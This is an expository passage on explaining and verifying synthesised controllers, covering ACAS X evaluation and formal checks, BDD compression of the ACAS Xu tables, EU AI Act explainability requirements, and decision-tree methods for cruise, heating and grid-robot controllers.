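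The other region occurs much earlier, when both aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude. Either may still drift up or down, so it is better to wait until it is clear which will be higher. The fourth and fifth rows of the example have the same pattern, with an alert when the aircraft are one level apart but not when they are at the same level. The example would also reproduce the late region if the pilot could not react within one step. "Climb" would then have a cost of 550 in the first row, and no alert would have the lowest cost.

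The shape of a plot results from the model and the penalties, so an engineer has to know both to explain it. Knowing them also makes it possible to disagree with them. For example, someone might think that pilots should get a warning even when it is probably too late, and that the penalties are therefore wrong for these last seconds.

It is unclear how much slices help with the full table. Kochenderfer and colleagues caution that their plots come from a highly simplified model and do not accurately reflect how ACAS X behaves. The 2015 version had 25 values for each of the two vertical speeds and 33 for the state of the previous advisory, so a complete set would have 25 · 25 · 33 = 20,625 slices. Engineers can only look at a sample or choose slices where they already suspect a problem.

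### What acceptance rested on

Holland and colleagues describe how developers spent 15 months tuning the system in nine rounds before the first flight test. In each round, they computed a new table, simulated it alongside TCAS, listed what they did not like, and adjusted the penalties. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, which disrupt a flight more than an instruction to level off. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. In the following rounds, milder advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents. Engineers could thus trace unwanted behaviour to a missing penalty without reading the table. But they could not predict how a new penalty would affect advisories in other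 situations, so they had to repeat the simulations each time. TCAS has the same difficulty, though recomputing a table is much quicker than revising TCAS's interconnected rules.

The developers measured safety using an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, based on nine months of radar recordings from the United States. They used it to generate millions of encounters and calculate the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. Near collisions caused by the system itself, which usually worry reviewers most, also fell by half.

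These figures are better evidence than the table's optimality, because the encounter model comes from recorded flights and is separate from the MDP. However, the team tuned the penalties over nine rounds against largely the same material, so the results may slightly overstate how well the final version performs. A second encounter model, from European data, provided an additional check.

To assess whether pilots would accept the system, the team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters, recorded around busy airports, in which TCAS had been active. ACAS X cut alerts by half or more, and disruptive alerts by 28%. Pilots are surprised when an advisory reverses direction, and they are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them even if this is the safest course. ACAS X issued fewer than half as many advisories of each kind as TCAS. The team also examined individual encounters by hand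 and tested the timing of alerts in a flight simulator.

So pilots influenced the logic through what they saw and heard in the cockpit, without needing to understand the table. The logic did have to behave in ways they could make sense of, which is one reason for the penalty on reversals.

Simulations of typical encounters can easily miss rare failures. If a near collision has a probability of one in a billion, developers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability directly. Researchers therefore also tested prototypes of ACAS X with the method described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), in which a learning algorithm searches for the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. The method helps to find weaknesses but cannot show that none are left.

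Katz and colleagues report two major flight tests during development, in which crews flew 279 scripted encounters. The tests served to check the simulations against reality and get pilots' feedback, and they uncovered several problems. The encounters were far too few to measure collision risk, but that was not the aim. In a later evaluation, airline-type crews flew with the system across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. This led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts, which announce a nearby aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre, and adjustments to the tracking software.

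RTCA, the US organisation that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. Its standard specifies the required performance and tests, and provides the logic as program code. Manufacturers can install the table as it is, whereas they previously had to translate a complicated set of rules into their own software. Regulators then approve each manufacturer's equipment, its installation in a type of aircraft, and the procedures for pilots and controllers.

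Pilots and controllers learn about the system through training and from booklets that describe how it works, how often it alerts and what to do when it does. After approval, researchers, operators and regulators continue to monitor it for faults by collecting the messages that the equipment broadcasts whenever it recommends a manoeuvre. Engineers understood how the controller was produced, and everyone else had evidence of how it behaved. In Lipton's terms, nobody in this process had to simulate it in their head.

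### Comparing the table with proved safe regions

While ACAS X was still under development, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked its table against mathematical proofs in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The table was too large to prove anything about directly, so they first worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning a set of positions and speeds from which the advisory, if the pilot follows it, cannot lead to a near collision. A theorem prover confirmed that these regions are safe under the assumptions of their model. They then compared the table's advice with the regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

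The safe regions are much easier to understand than the table. Their boundaries are straight lines and parabolas that follow from the aircraft's path, for example a curve while the pilot begins to climb and then a line once the climb reaches 1,500 feet per minute. An algorithm could have derived the formulas, but the group worked them out by hand because automatically derived formulas are often very large and hard to interpret.

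With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 97.7% of the grid points passed. That figure includes points where no advisory was provably safe, so it is not the share of states in which the advice was safe. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples: the table's advisory was outside the safe region, although another advisory would have been inside it.

In one counterexample, a climbing aircraft is 4,000 feet horizontally from a descending intruder, which is 1,200 feet higher. If both continued, they would pass each other's altitude early and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they met horizontally. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder comes within 67 feet vertically. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers set about improving.

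Many counterexamples were less serious than they looked, because the safe regions assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. ACAS X can revise its advice every second and often deliberately starts with a mild advisory. The follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), allowed for one later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The remaining cases deserve more attention, because a later advisory may come too late to correct them. The group gave the developers a selection of these cases as test scenarios.

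This work covered every grid point but not the whole system. It assumed that both aircraft fly straight, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and that ACAS X knows the exact positions. It left out the costs added during flight and the states between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates and can select an advisory that is not the best one at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. Simulations had independently found one of the faults, which suggests that the two methods partly overlap.

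Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed one of the main restrictions by letting the intruder manoeuvre. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible moves within limits on its acceleration, and prove that the pilot can still avoid a near collision if the advisory meets certain conditions. Their proofs for sequences of advisories let the intruder change its vertical speed but do not yet let it turn. The proofs apply to ACAS X only where its advisories meet those conditions, and measuring how often they do would require a new comparison with the table.

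### Compressing the tables for drones

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also recommend turns. Its horizontal logic uses five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes, which is too much for many small aircraft. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the tables in far less space. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of these networks in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of the states that need one.

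Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into binary decision diagrams (BDDs) instead. The BDDs give the same advice as the tables at every grid point and need only 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each. They are smaller partly because they store only the best advisory and not the costs.

This did not make the logic readable. The BDD for one of the tables has 483,638 nodes, and the program generated from all five BDDs has about 1.5 million lines. The software also reordered the bits to save space, so a path through the diagram tests two bits of the distance, then some bits of the intruder's heading and bearing, then some bits of the speeds, and returns to the distance near the end, which is not how an engineer would describe an encounter. Because the BDDs leave out the costs, a reader can't tell whether "weak left" was clearly the best choice or barely better than "weak right". The system also needs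 the costs when there are several intruders, so the BDDs can handle only one.

The compression did make the tables easier to check. An engineer can specify an expected property, and the computer either confirms it for all grid points or returns a state that violates it. For example, the tables should advise that no manoeuvre is needed when a slower aircraft follows far enough behind, and all five do. But four of ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the neural networks failed in at least one of the original tables.

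Such a failure means that either the table gives bad advice in that state or the property was wrong, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which should count as the reference. As with the bus arbiter, someone has to look at a concrete example and decide. The diagrams can supply that example quickly, which is probably more useful to an engineer than half a million nodes to read.

The order of the bits also gives information about the whole table that would be hard to see in individual slices, and nobody had to read the diagram to get it. The software put most bits for the time until vertical separation is lost at the end of the diagram, which suggests that this variable has little influence on the advice.

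### What the law requires

Developers of tools for simplifying controllers have argued that the law may require explanations. ACAS X is a good test of this argument because it is opaque, safety-critical and already approved.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so TCAS is most likely not covered. ACAS X is harder to classify because people wrote its model and penalties, but a computer derived the advice from them.

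If ACAS X is an AI system, it would also fit the Act's definition of a safety component, whose failure endangers people or property. Safety components of certain regulated products count as high-risk. Article 13 requires that users of a high-risk system receive instructions and be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to override or stop it. Neither article requires that anyone be able to follow the internal logic step by step. The required technical documentation comes closer, since it must explain the general logic, the main design choices and what the system optimises for. For ACAS X, a description of the model and the penalties would probably be enough. Article 86 gives an explicit right to an explanation, but it concerns decisions about individuals in areas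 such as employment and credit.

Articles 13 and 14 do not bind aircraft manufacturers directly, because the Act leaves aviation to aviation law. Article 108 only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new aviation rules on AI safety components. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date when those requirements would start to apply to high-risk systems in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028.

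EASA's guidance goes further than the Act. It describes operational explainability as giving users understandable and relevant information about how a system arrived at its result, at the right time and in the right amount of detail. Like TCAS, ACAS X announces "Climb, climb" and shows which vertical speeds to aim for and which to avoid, but it gives no reason. However, the guidance is not binding, and it currently covers only machine learning, which excludes a table computed by dynamic programming. The proposed extension to reinforcement learning, which solves the same kind of decision problem by trial and error, could bring systems like ACAS X closer to its scope.

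The claim about the law is therefore true only in a limited sense. European rules may require developers to document how such a controller was developed and to help users interpret its output, but they do not require a readable table. Giving pilots a reason for each advisory might even do harm, because they have to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds and their procedures already give the advisory priority over the air traffic controller's instructions. Engineers and investigators who examine an encounter afterwards have more time, and EASA's guidance also includes explanations for them.

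## A cruise controller rewritten as a decision tree

Converting the ACAS Xu tables to BDDs made them smaller but no easier to read. Researchers in Munich and Aalborg had more success with a simpler vehicle. They turned a cruise controller with about 300,000 states into an 11-node decision tree that a reader can check with school physics, and they found an error in the model in the process.

### The driving task

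Two cars drive one behind the other in a single lane. The rear car, Ego, has a distance sensor and runs the controller. Once a second, Ego accelerates at 2 m/s², keeps its speed or brakes at 2 m/s², without knowing which of these the front car will then choose. Either car may drive backwards, down to a minimum velocity. The specification in Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* requires only that the distance stay above 5 (presumably metres). If Ego chooses at random, it has about an 85% chance of violating this requirement within 100 seconds.

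The synthesis tool Uppaal Stratego solves the task in two stages. It first computes every action that keeps Ego safe whatever the front car does. Under this permissive controller, Ego could stay parked or reverse forever. The tool therefore simulates many runs to learn which safe actions keep Ego close to the front car. This reduced the average distance after 100 seconds from 138 to 24.

Uppaal Stratego outputs either controller as a very long list. In *SOS*, Ashok, Křetínský and colleagues (2019) converted the optimised controller into a tree. In *dtControl*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) presented a tool that reads controllers from several synthesis programs and writes them as trees, as pictures and as nested if-statements in C, so an engineer can read the same tree that runs in the car. Ashok and colleagues extended the tool in 2021 as dtControl 2.0, and in *Algebraically explainable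 controllers*, Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023) automated a step that had needed an expert.

| Paper | Controller | Size as a list | Tree with tests on single variables | Smaller trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues, 2019 | one optimised action per state | 5,931,154 entries, of which 304,752 involve a decision | 2,713 nodes | about 1,250 after pruning |
| Ashok and colleagues, 2020 | all safe actions | 295,615 states | 987 nodes | 783 with linear tests, 3 after determinisation |
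| Ashok and colleagues, 2021 | all safe actions | about 300,000 lines, 418 MB | 987 nodes | 3 after determinisation, 11 with an expert's tests |
| Jüngermann and colleagues, 2023 | all safe actions, corrected model | 320,523 states | 869 nodes | 369 with linear tests, 11 with quadratic tests |

The expert's 11-node tree from 2021 uses a minimum velocity of −6, but the model with 295,615 states used −10. The last row is therefore the fairest comparison, since both trees there represent the same controller.

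### Learning a tree from a table

A made-up controller with eight states shows how the learning works. Each state consists of the distance to the front car and the closing speed, which is how much faster Ego is driving than that car. "Any" means Ego may brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

| Distance | Closing speed 0 | Closing speed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | brake | brake |
| 20 | any | brake |
| 30 | any | any |
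| 40 | any | any |

The algorithm looks for the test, or predicate, that best separates the states with different entries. It usually measures this by entropy, which is 0 if all states in a group have the same entry and increases the more mixed they are:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the different entries, where p is the share of states with that entry.

With three "brake" and five "any", the whole table has an entropy of 0.95. For each possible test, the algorithm calculates the entropy of the two resulting groups and averages them, weighted by the number of states:

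| Test | If yes | If no | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance ≤ 10 | 2 brake | 1 brake, 5 any | 0.49 |
| distance ≤ 20 | 3 brake, 1 any | 4 any | 0.41 |
| distance ≤ 30 | 3 brake, 3 any | 2 any | 0.75 |
| closing speed ≤ 0 | 1 brake, 3 any | 2 brake, 2 any | 0.91 |

The best test is "distance ≤ 20". The "no" group is already uniform and becomes a leaf. The algorithm repeats the procedure on the other group until every leaf is uniform:

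```
distance ≤ 20?
├─ yes: distance ≤ 10?
│       ├─ yes: brake
│       └─ no:  closing speed ≤ 0?
│               ├─ yes: any
│               └─ no:  brake
└─ no:  any
```

In machine learning, developers usually stop growing a tree before it fits every example, because it would also fit the errors in the data. A synthesised table has no such errors, and its guarantee depends on every row. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues gave the example of a leaf with ten states, in which one action is safe in all ten, a second in eight and a third in only one. A majority vote would allow the second action and make the controller unsafe in two states. Their trees allow an action only if it is safe in every state of the leaf. Every run under the tree is therefore also possible under the table, so it cannot violate the specification.

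Picking the best test at each step does not always produce the smallest tree. Ashok and colleagues cite a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that constructing an optimal tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The difficulty appears even in the special case where Ego may accelerate in one state and must brake in all others, and each test picks out some group of the braking states. To separate the one state from the rest, the tests on its path must together pick out every braking state. The smallest tree therefore uses the fewest groups that cover all the braking states. Finding these groups is the set cover problem, which is also NP-complete.

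### Choosing actions that keep the tree small

In the eight-state example, braking is safe in every state, so a tree that only has to contain one safe action per state needs just a single leaf, "brake". The real cruise controller's determinised tree is similar. It has three nodes and is safe and easy to understand, but it is useless as a cruise controller. Ego brakes until it reaches minimum velocity, which is negative, so it ends up driving in reverse.

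The size of a determinised tree depends on how the safe actions are chosen. When Ashok and colleagues chose a random safe action for each state of the cruise controller, the tree grew to 382,737 nodes, more than the table has states. Always choosing the safe action closest to zero gave 563 nodes. The three-node tree came from the MaxFreq method, which chooses actions while building the tree. At each node, it counts how often each action occurs among the remaining states and assigns each state whichever of its safe actions has the highest count. It then selects the best test and repeats the count in both branches.

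MaxFreq still fixes the actions before it compares the tests, whereas dtControl 2.0 scores each test by how many actions the states on each side share. If one state allows {a, b, c}, another {a, b, d} and a third {x, y}, ordinary entropy treats the three sets as equally different. The new measure favours tests that keep the first two states together, because a single leaf with a or b works for both.

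If safety is all that matters, determinisation can be very informative. In another of the group's examples, a controller switches two heaters to keep ten rooms at the right temperature. The tree for all safe actions has 17,297 nodes, but MaxFreq reduces it to seven. The smaller tree's three tests use the temperatures of only two rooms, so the other eight rooms do not need sensors.

The cruise controller is also judged on its distance to the front car, added up over a run, so lower scores are better. As a compromise, Ashok and colleagues (2019) merged neighbouring leaves that shared a safe action, then optimised again with the remaining actions. The exact tree scored 2,627, and a tree of about 1,250 nodes scored 4,210. Removing another 118 nodes left a tree of 1,131 but raised the score to 14,039, a jump that would not have been clear from the node counts alone. Other researchers have saved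 nodes by giving up exactness altogether.

### A test derived from the braking distance

The alternative is to keep all the safe actions and use better tests, such as linear tests, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a number. In the eight-state example, the single test "distance − 2.5 · closing speed ≤ 15" separates the two entries, so the tree shrinks from seven nodes to three. The real controller's tree shrank less, from 987 nodes to 783, partly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, which linear tests can only approximate.

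Ashok and colleagues instead used the laws of motion to work out when Ego can safely accelerate. In the worst case, the front car immediately brakes to minimum velocity. Ego accelerates for one second before it responds, then brakes to the same velocity. The distance then stays constant, so it only has to be above 5 at that point.

With a minimum velocity of −6, it helps to compare both cars with an imaginary car that reverses at 6 m/s throughout. Let d be the distance at the start, v_f the front car's velocity and v_e Ego's:

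- While braking, the front car moves (v_f + 6)²/4 metres further forward than the imaginary car.
- In its second of acceleration, Ego moves v_e + 7 metres further forward than the imaginary car.
- While braking from v_e + 2 to −6, Ego gains another (v_e + 8)²/4 metres.

The final distance is d + (v_f + 6)²/4 − (v_e + 7) − (v_e + 8)²/4. Requiring this to be above 5 and simplifying gives the test:

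d + v_f²/4 − v_e²/4 + 3v_f − 5v_e > 19

If both cars are driving at 10 m/s, Ego may accelerate when the distance between them is more than 39 metres. The same reasoning, without the second of acceleration, shows that Ego may keep its speed when the distance is more than 21 metres. At shorter distances, it must brake.

The 11-node tree relies mainly on these two tests. The other three cover cars already at their minimum or maximum velocity. The tree still contains every safe action, so a driver or a program that optimises for distance has as much freedom as with the original table.

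dtControl 2.0 lets an expert enter such tests, if necessary with unknown coefficients for the tool to fill in. The expert can also see how well each candidate separates the states and pick one that makes sense over one that scores slightly better. A setting can restrict complicated tests to cases where they are, say, at least twice as good as simple ones.

Jüngermann and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on the expert's formula. They added the squares and products of the variables to the table and used a standard machine-learning method, the support vector machine, to find a boundary between states with different safe actions. The first tests had up to 25 terms with long decimal coefficients. The tool then dropped irrelevant variables and rounded the coefficients, as long as every state stayed on the correct side of the boundary. One simplified test differed from the hand-derived formula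 only in its constant. A wrong constant could cause a crash, but the tool checks the finished tree against every row of the table, so it would report any resulting error in a listed state.

### The error in the model

The readable controller made it obvious that Ego, oddly, braked when the front car was far away. Jüngermann and colleagues explain that both cars could drive at full speed when they were about 150 metres apart, but Ego had to slow down as the distance approached 200 metres, the limit of its sensor.

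The cause was a rule about cars leaving the sensor's range. Once the front car was more than 200 metres away, the model allowed a new car to appear at the edge of the range with any velocity. A car driving away at 20 m/s could disappear, and moments later a car reversing towards Ego at 10 m/s could take its place. If Ego was driving at 20 m/s, it had to lose 30 m/s relative to the new car. At a deceleration of 2 m/s², that takes 15 seconds, during which the cars come 225 metres closer. Ego could stay safe only by slowing down before the front car disappeared.

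The controller was correct for its model, but the model contained an unintended danger. Jüngermann and colleagues corrected the model by changing the minimum velocity from −10 to −6 m/s and extending the sensor's range to 250 metres. Ego then has to lose at most 26 m/s, which takes 169 metres.

Simulations might not have exposed this error, because the distance rarely exceeded 70 metres under the optimised controller, so Ego would seldom have been in the affected states. This case is better evidence for reading controllers than the forklift project, where Maoz and Ringert discovered most faults by running the robot. However, the readers were experts who had developed the tool, and nobody has tested whether other engineers would have noticed the error.

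The type of tree also matters. Ashok and colleagues credited the discovery to a tree with very few nodes in 2020, then mentioned it in connection with the 11-node tree a year later. The three-node tree can at most have raised the suspicion, because it makes Ego brake everywhere even if the model is correct. Only a tree that includes all the safe actions can show that Ego had no alternative to braking at 190 metres.

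### Merging repeated subtrees

A decision tree often repeats the same series of tests in several places. Predicate decision diagrams, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2025, keep the tests of a learned tree, such as "distance ≤ 20", but merge identical parts as in a binary decision diagram (BDD).

The construction starts with a finished tree and treats each of its tests as a yes/no variable. Merging requires the tests to come in the same order on every path, which can make the diagram much larger at first. The software then reduces it in three steps:

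1. It swaps neighbouring tests in the order and keeps the changes that make the diagram smaller.
2. It removes contradictory paths, such as one on which "distance ≤ 10" is true and "distance ≤ 20" is false.
3. It simplifies the diagram further by allowing any result for states that are not in the controller's table.

The tree for the original cruise model has 493 tests. Imposing a common order increased this to 1,091, and the three steps then reduced it to 554, 479 and 476. Merging therefore removed only 17 tests compared with the original tree. In the heating example, merging reduced the number of tests from 8,648 to 344 because the tree repeated the same decisions many times.

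Across 25 benchmarks, the diagrams were on average 16% smaller than the trees. They were smaller in eight cases, the same size in eight and larger in nine. Without the heating example, the average reduction would be about 4%. Compared with BDDs that test individual bits, the diagrams were 77% smaller on average, but ordinary trees were already 73% smaller.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare merging to avoiding duplicated code, which also makes programs easier to understand. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. The advantage is probably greatest for someone studying the whole controller, because merging does not necessarily shorten the path to a single decision.

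### Fewer nodes, harder tests

An obvious objection to these comparisons is that they count tests without considering how difficult each one is. The heating controller shows how much this can matter:

| Version | Number of tests | Typical test | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 8,648 | one temperature against a number | all |
| Predicate decision diagram | 344 | one temperature against a number | all |
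| Tree with linear tests | 53 | a weighted sum of temperatures | all |
| Tree with quadratic tests | 24 | a formula with up to 35 terms | all |
| Determinised tree | 3 | one temperature against a number | one per state |

The quadratic tree has 24 tests, the fewest possible for a tree that keeps all the safe actions. But Jüngermann and colleagues concede that it is not particularly explainable, and a reader might well prefer the 344 simple tests. The quadratic test for the cruise controller is much easier to understand because each part of it corresponds to a stage of braking. The number of terms matters less than whether someone can explain where they come from. Jüngermann and colleagues' tool does not generate such an explanation automatically, though they would like one that does.

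A decision tree can be clearer when it is larger than the minimum size. The cruise controller has five different sets of safe actions, so a tree of nine nodes is theoretically possible. The tree that Jüngermann and colleagues' tool found has 11, because two of its leaves contain the same set, "brake or keep speed". One leaf is for cars already at maximum velocity and the other is for cars that could accelerate but would risk a crash, a difference that merging the leaves would hide.

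Some controllers need a large tree even with the best tests. A helicopter controller from the same benchmarks has so many different sets of safe actions that any tree containing all of them needs at least 475 nodes. For a truck with a trailer, the minimum is 1,839 nodes. Engineers then have to either give up some of the safe actions or accept a tree that nobody will read in full.

### Between the grid points

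The other objection is that a tree can match the table in every listed state and still may be unsafe, because a real car also passes through states that are not in the table. In the eight-state example, the tree allows any action at a distance of 15 and a closing speed of 0. The table contains only the distances 10, where Ego must brake, and 20, where it need not, so the tree's output for 15 depends on where the algorithm happened to place its tests.

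There are also gaps in time, because the controller decides only once a second. Suppose Ego is closing in at 2 m/s and starts to brake while the front car accelerates. After one second, the distance is the same as before, but halfway through it was half a metre shorter. This is harmless in the cruise model because the smallest permitted whole-number distance is 6. In other systems, a brief violation between two decisions could be serious.

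One solution is to cover the gaps during synthesis. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues used a method that calculates guaranteed bounds on how the real system can move between the listed states, and accepted an action only if everything within those bounds was safe. The resulting tree was slightly smaller, with 2,713 nodes compared with 2,899 without the extra guarantee.

Many trees, such as those that imitate a neural network, do not come from synthesis and need checking afterwards. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) presented the first algorithm that does this directly for continuous time. The algorithm passes the set of all possible initial states down the tree. If a test is true for some states and false for others, it splits the set and follows both branches. For each leaf it reaches, it calculates a region that contains every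 state the system could pass through before the next decision. It then repeats the process with the states possible at the time of that decision.

If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, the tree is safe for the period examined. The regions are usually somewhat too large, so the algorithm may fail to verify a safe tree, but it never verifies an unsafe one. Schilling and colleagues verified several trees that imitate neural networks, including one that flies a quadrotor through a narrow corridor. They also proved that no algorithm can decide whether a tree is safe in every case if the system runs forever, even if its motion is very simple. If the system runs for a limited time, the problem is decidable but still very hard in the worst case.

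Their implementation handles only tests on single variables. It could in principle check the cruise controller's 987-node tree, but not the 11-node tree that uses a braking-distance formula. Engineers who want both a readable tree and a guarantee that holds between grid points currently have to build that guarantee into the synthesis or extend the verification method to quadratic tests.

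## A grid robot and the price of a shorter explanation

Some controllers, like the one for the truck with a trailer, are too large to read as decision trees even with well-chosen tests. Kinská and colleagues shrink such trees by accepting a slightly worse controller. Their tool, dtControl 2+ε, takes an MDP, a goal and a number ε, and builds a small decision tree that is ε-optimal, meaning its chance of success is at most ε below the best possible. For goals measured in time or cost, ε limits the extra time or cost instead.

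### From 33 nodes to five

Their main example is a robot on a hillside, which the model divides into a grid. The robot has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle. It can move up, down, left or right, but each time it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead.

The model checker Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in MDPs, finds a controller with the highest possible chance of success. dtControl 2.0 writes this controller as an exact tree with 33 nodes. Some nodes matter only in states the robot never visits, such as those in the column x = 0. Leaving out these states, and others where the choice makes no difference, reduces the tree to 21 nodes without changing the robot's chance of success. If that chance may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough.

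The five-node tree has two tests and three leaves. It sends the robot up to the top edge, along it to the right edge, and then down. The climb is risky in some cells, where an obstacle lies further down the slope and the robot would do better to move right first. The robot hits the obstacle only if it slides repeatedly, and three slides in a row, for example, have a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. On average, the short tree causes at most one additional failure per thousand missions.

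### How the tool decides what to leave out

The tool can start from a permissive controller, because the tree can be smaller when there are more actions to choose from. If the goal is only to stay safe, the tool can allow every action that keeps the chance of success at its maximum. This rule can fail when the goal is to reach a place. Suppose a robot is in one of two cells side by side, with an exit at each end. Moving left or right is optimal in both cells, because the robot can still reach an exit afterwards. But if it always goes right in the left cell and left in the right cell, it never gets out. The tool therefore allows only optimal actions that may bring the robot closer to the goal. Where all actions are equally good, it also allows a random choice, which gets the robot out eventually.

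Next, the tool removes states that the tree can ignore:

| Type of state | Why the tree can ignore it |
|---|---|
| Unreachable | The controller never gets there from the initial state. |
| Free choice | Every available action is allowed, or only one is available. |
| Dominated | Whatever the controller does, it ends up in the same later state. |
| Low-stakes | The best and worst possible play from here on differ by at most ε in their chance of success. |

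On average, less than 1% of a model's states remained after this step.

The tool then learns a tree from the remaining states, much as for the cruise controller. It can take tests from the conditions in the model's own description, so an expert doesn't have to supply them. It can also give more weight to important states, such as those that simulated runs visit often or where a mistake has serious consequences. It may also stop splitting while the states in a leaf still need different actions, and then it picks the action whose states have the most total weight. Ashok and colleagues had ruled out such majority votes for the cruise controller because they could make it unsafe. Here Storm checks the resulting tree, and if the loss exceeds ε, the tool learns the tree again with less early stopping, and eventually with none.

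Finally, the tool prunes the tree. It tries replacing each test that has two leaves below it with a single leaf, and Storm calculates the effect. The tool keeps the replacement that degrades the controller least, and repeats this until any further replacement would exceed ε. Because pruning requires many calculations, the tool attempts it only on trees with fewer than 50 nodes. On those trees, pruning removed between 50% and 79% of the nodes on average, depending on ε and the starting controller.

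### Why the losses do not add up

The guarantee for the finished tree is

V(s₀) − V_tree(s₀) ≤ ε,

where V(s₀) is the best possible chance of success from the initial state s₀, and V_tree(s₀) is the tree's chance of success from there.

Storm's check is enough to establish this for any particular tree. But Kinská and colleagues prove that removing states cannot by itself break the guarantee, however many the tool removes. This may seem surprising, because if each low-stakes state can cause a loss of up to ε, a thousand of them might be expected to cause a loss of up to 1,000ε.

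The proof sorts the possible runs by the first low-stakes state they reach. Up to that point, the controller has lost nothing. From then on it can lose at most ε, even if it makes the worst choice at every later step, including in other low-stakes states. The total loss is therefore

loss ≤ Σ P(s is the first low-stakes state reached) · ε ≤ ε, summed over all low-stakes states s,

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. For example, if 30% of runs reach state A first, 20% reach state B first and the rest reach neither, the loss is at most 0.5ε. This is true even if every run through A later passes through B.

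The argument works because the definition of a low-stakes state accounts for all later mistakes. If the tool dropped every state in which a single wrong action causes a loss of at most ε, the losses over a run through ten such states could add up to 10ε. The tool estimates the loss from single mistakes only to weight the states.

### Searching among small trees

An alternative approach is to search among small trees directly, without starting from an optimal controller. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPOT* that this can give better results because a small tree that imitates a complicated controller may use up its few tests on decisions that hardly affect the outcome.

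*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot in a slippery maze. With the fastest controller, the robot reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but any tree for that controller has a depth of at least 4, so some decisions take at least four tests. With the best tree of depth 2, the robot takes 13.3 steps on average. This tree steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner and gives poor directions inside that corner, where the robot rarely ends up.

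Their tool, dtPaynt, looks for the best tree up to a given depth. It starts with the set of all such trees and proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the best controller that uses, in each state, only actions that at least one tree in the set would take there. No tree in the set can do better than this controller.
2. If the controller is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the whole set.
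3. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether any tree in the set represents the controller exactly. If one does, it is the best tree in the set.
4. If none does, dtPaynt splits the set in two and repeats the procedure for each part.

With unlimited time, this finds the best tree. dtPaynt usually reached its 20-minute limit before it had covered all the trees, so it returned the best one it had found. It can handle models with a million states if a very small tree is good enough, but it performs poorly when good trees have to be deep. For one maze, its tree was 25 times smaller than dtControl's but scored only 0.76, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal.

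The number of possible trees explains the difficulty. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, in *In Search of Trees*, give the size of the search space for a tree of fixed shape with n tests as roughly

(number of possible tests)ⁿ · (number of actions)ⁿ⁺¹.

With 40 possible tests and two actions, there are about a million trees with three tests, but about 42 trillion with seven.

Demirović and colleagues search this space exhaustively, but skip trees that would behave exactly like one they have already tried. Suppose a tree tests whether an angle is at least 1, and the smallest angle in the run that passed is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so the next threshold worth trying is 3. For balancing a pole on a cart with trees of depth 2, skipping redundant trees reduced the number tried from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from about three seconds to a fifth of a second.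 At depth 3, with ten thresholds per variable, the search took 24 minutes on average. The method needs only a simulator, not a model, but it works only for systems without randomness, and it could not handle the sliding robot. The result is optimal only for the initial states and thresholds that the user chose.

Xiong and colleagues speed up the search by dividing it into rounds. Each round finds the best tree for the current estimate of each state's value, then updates the estimate. Optimality is guaranteed only within each round, so the final tree may not be the best overall.

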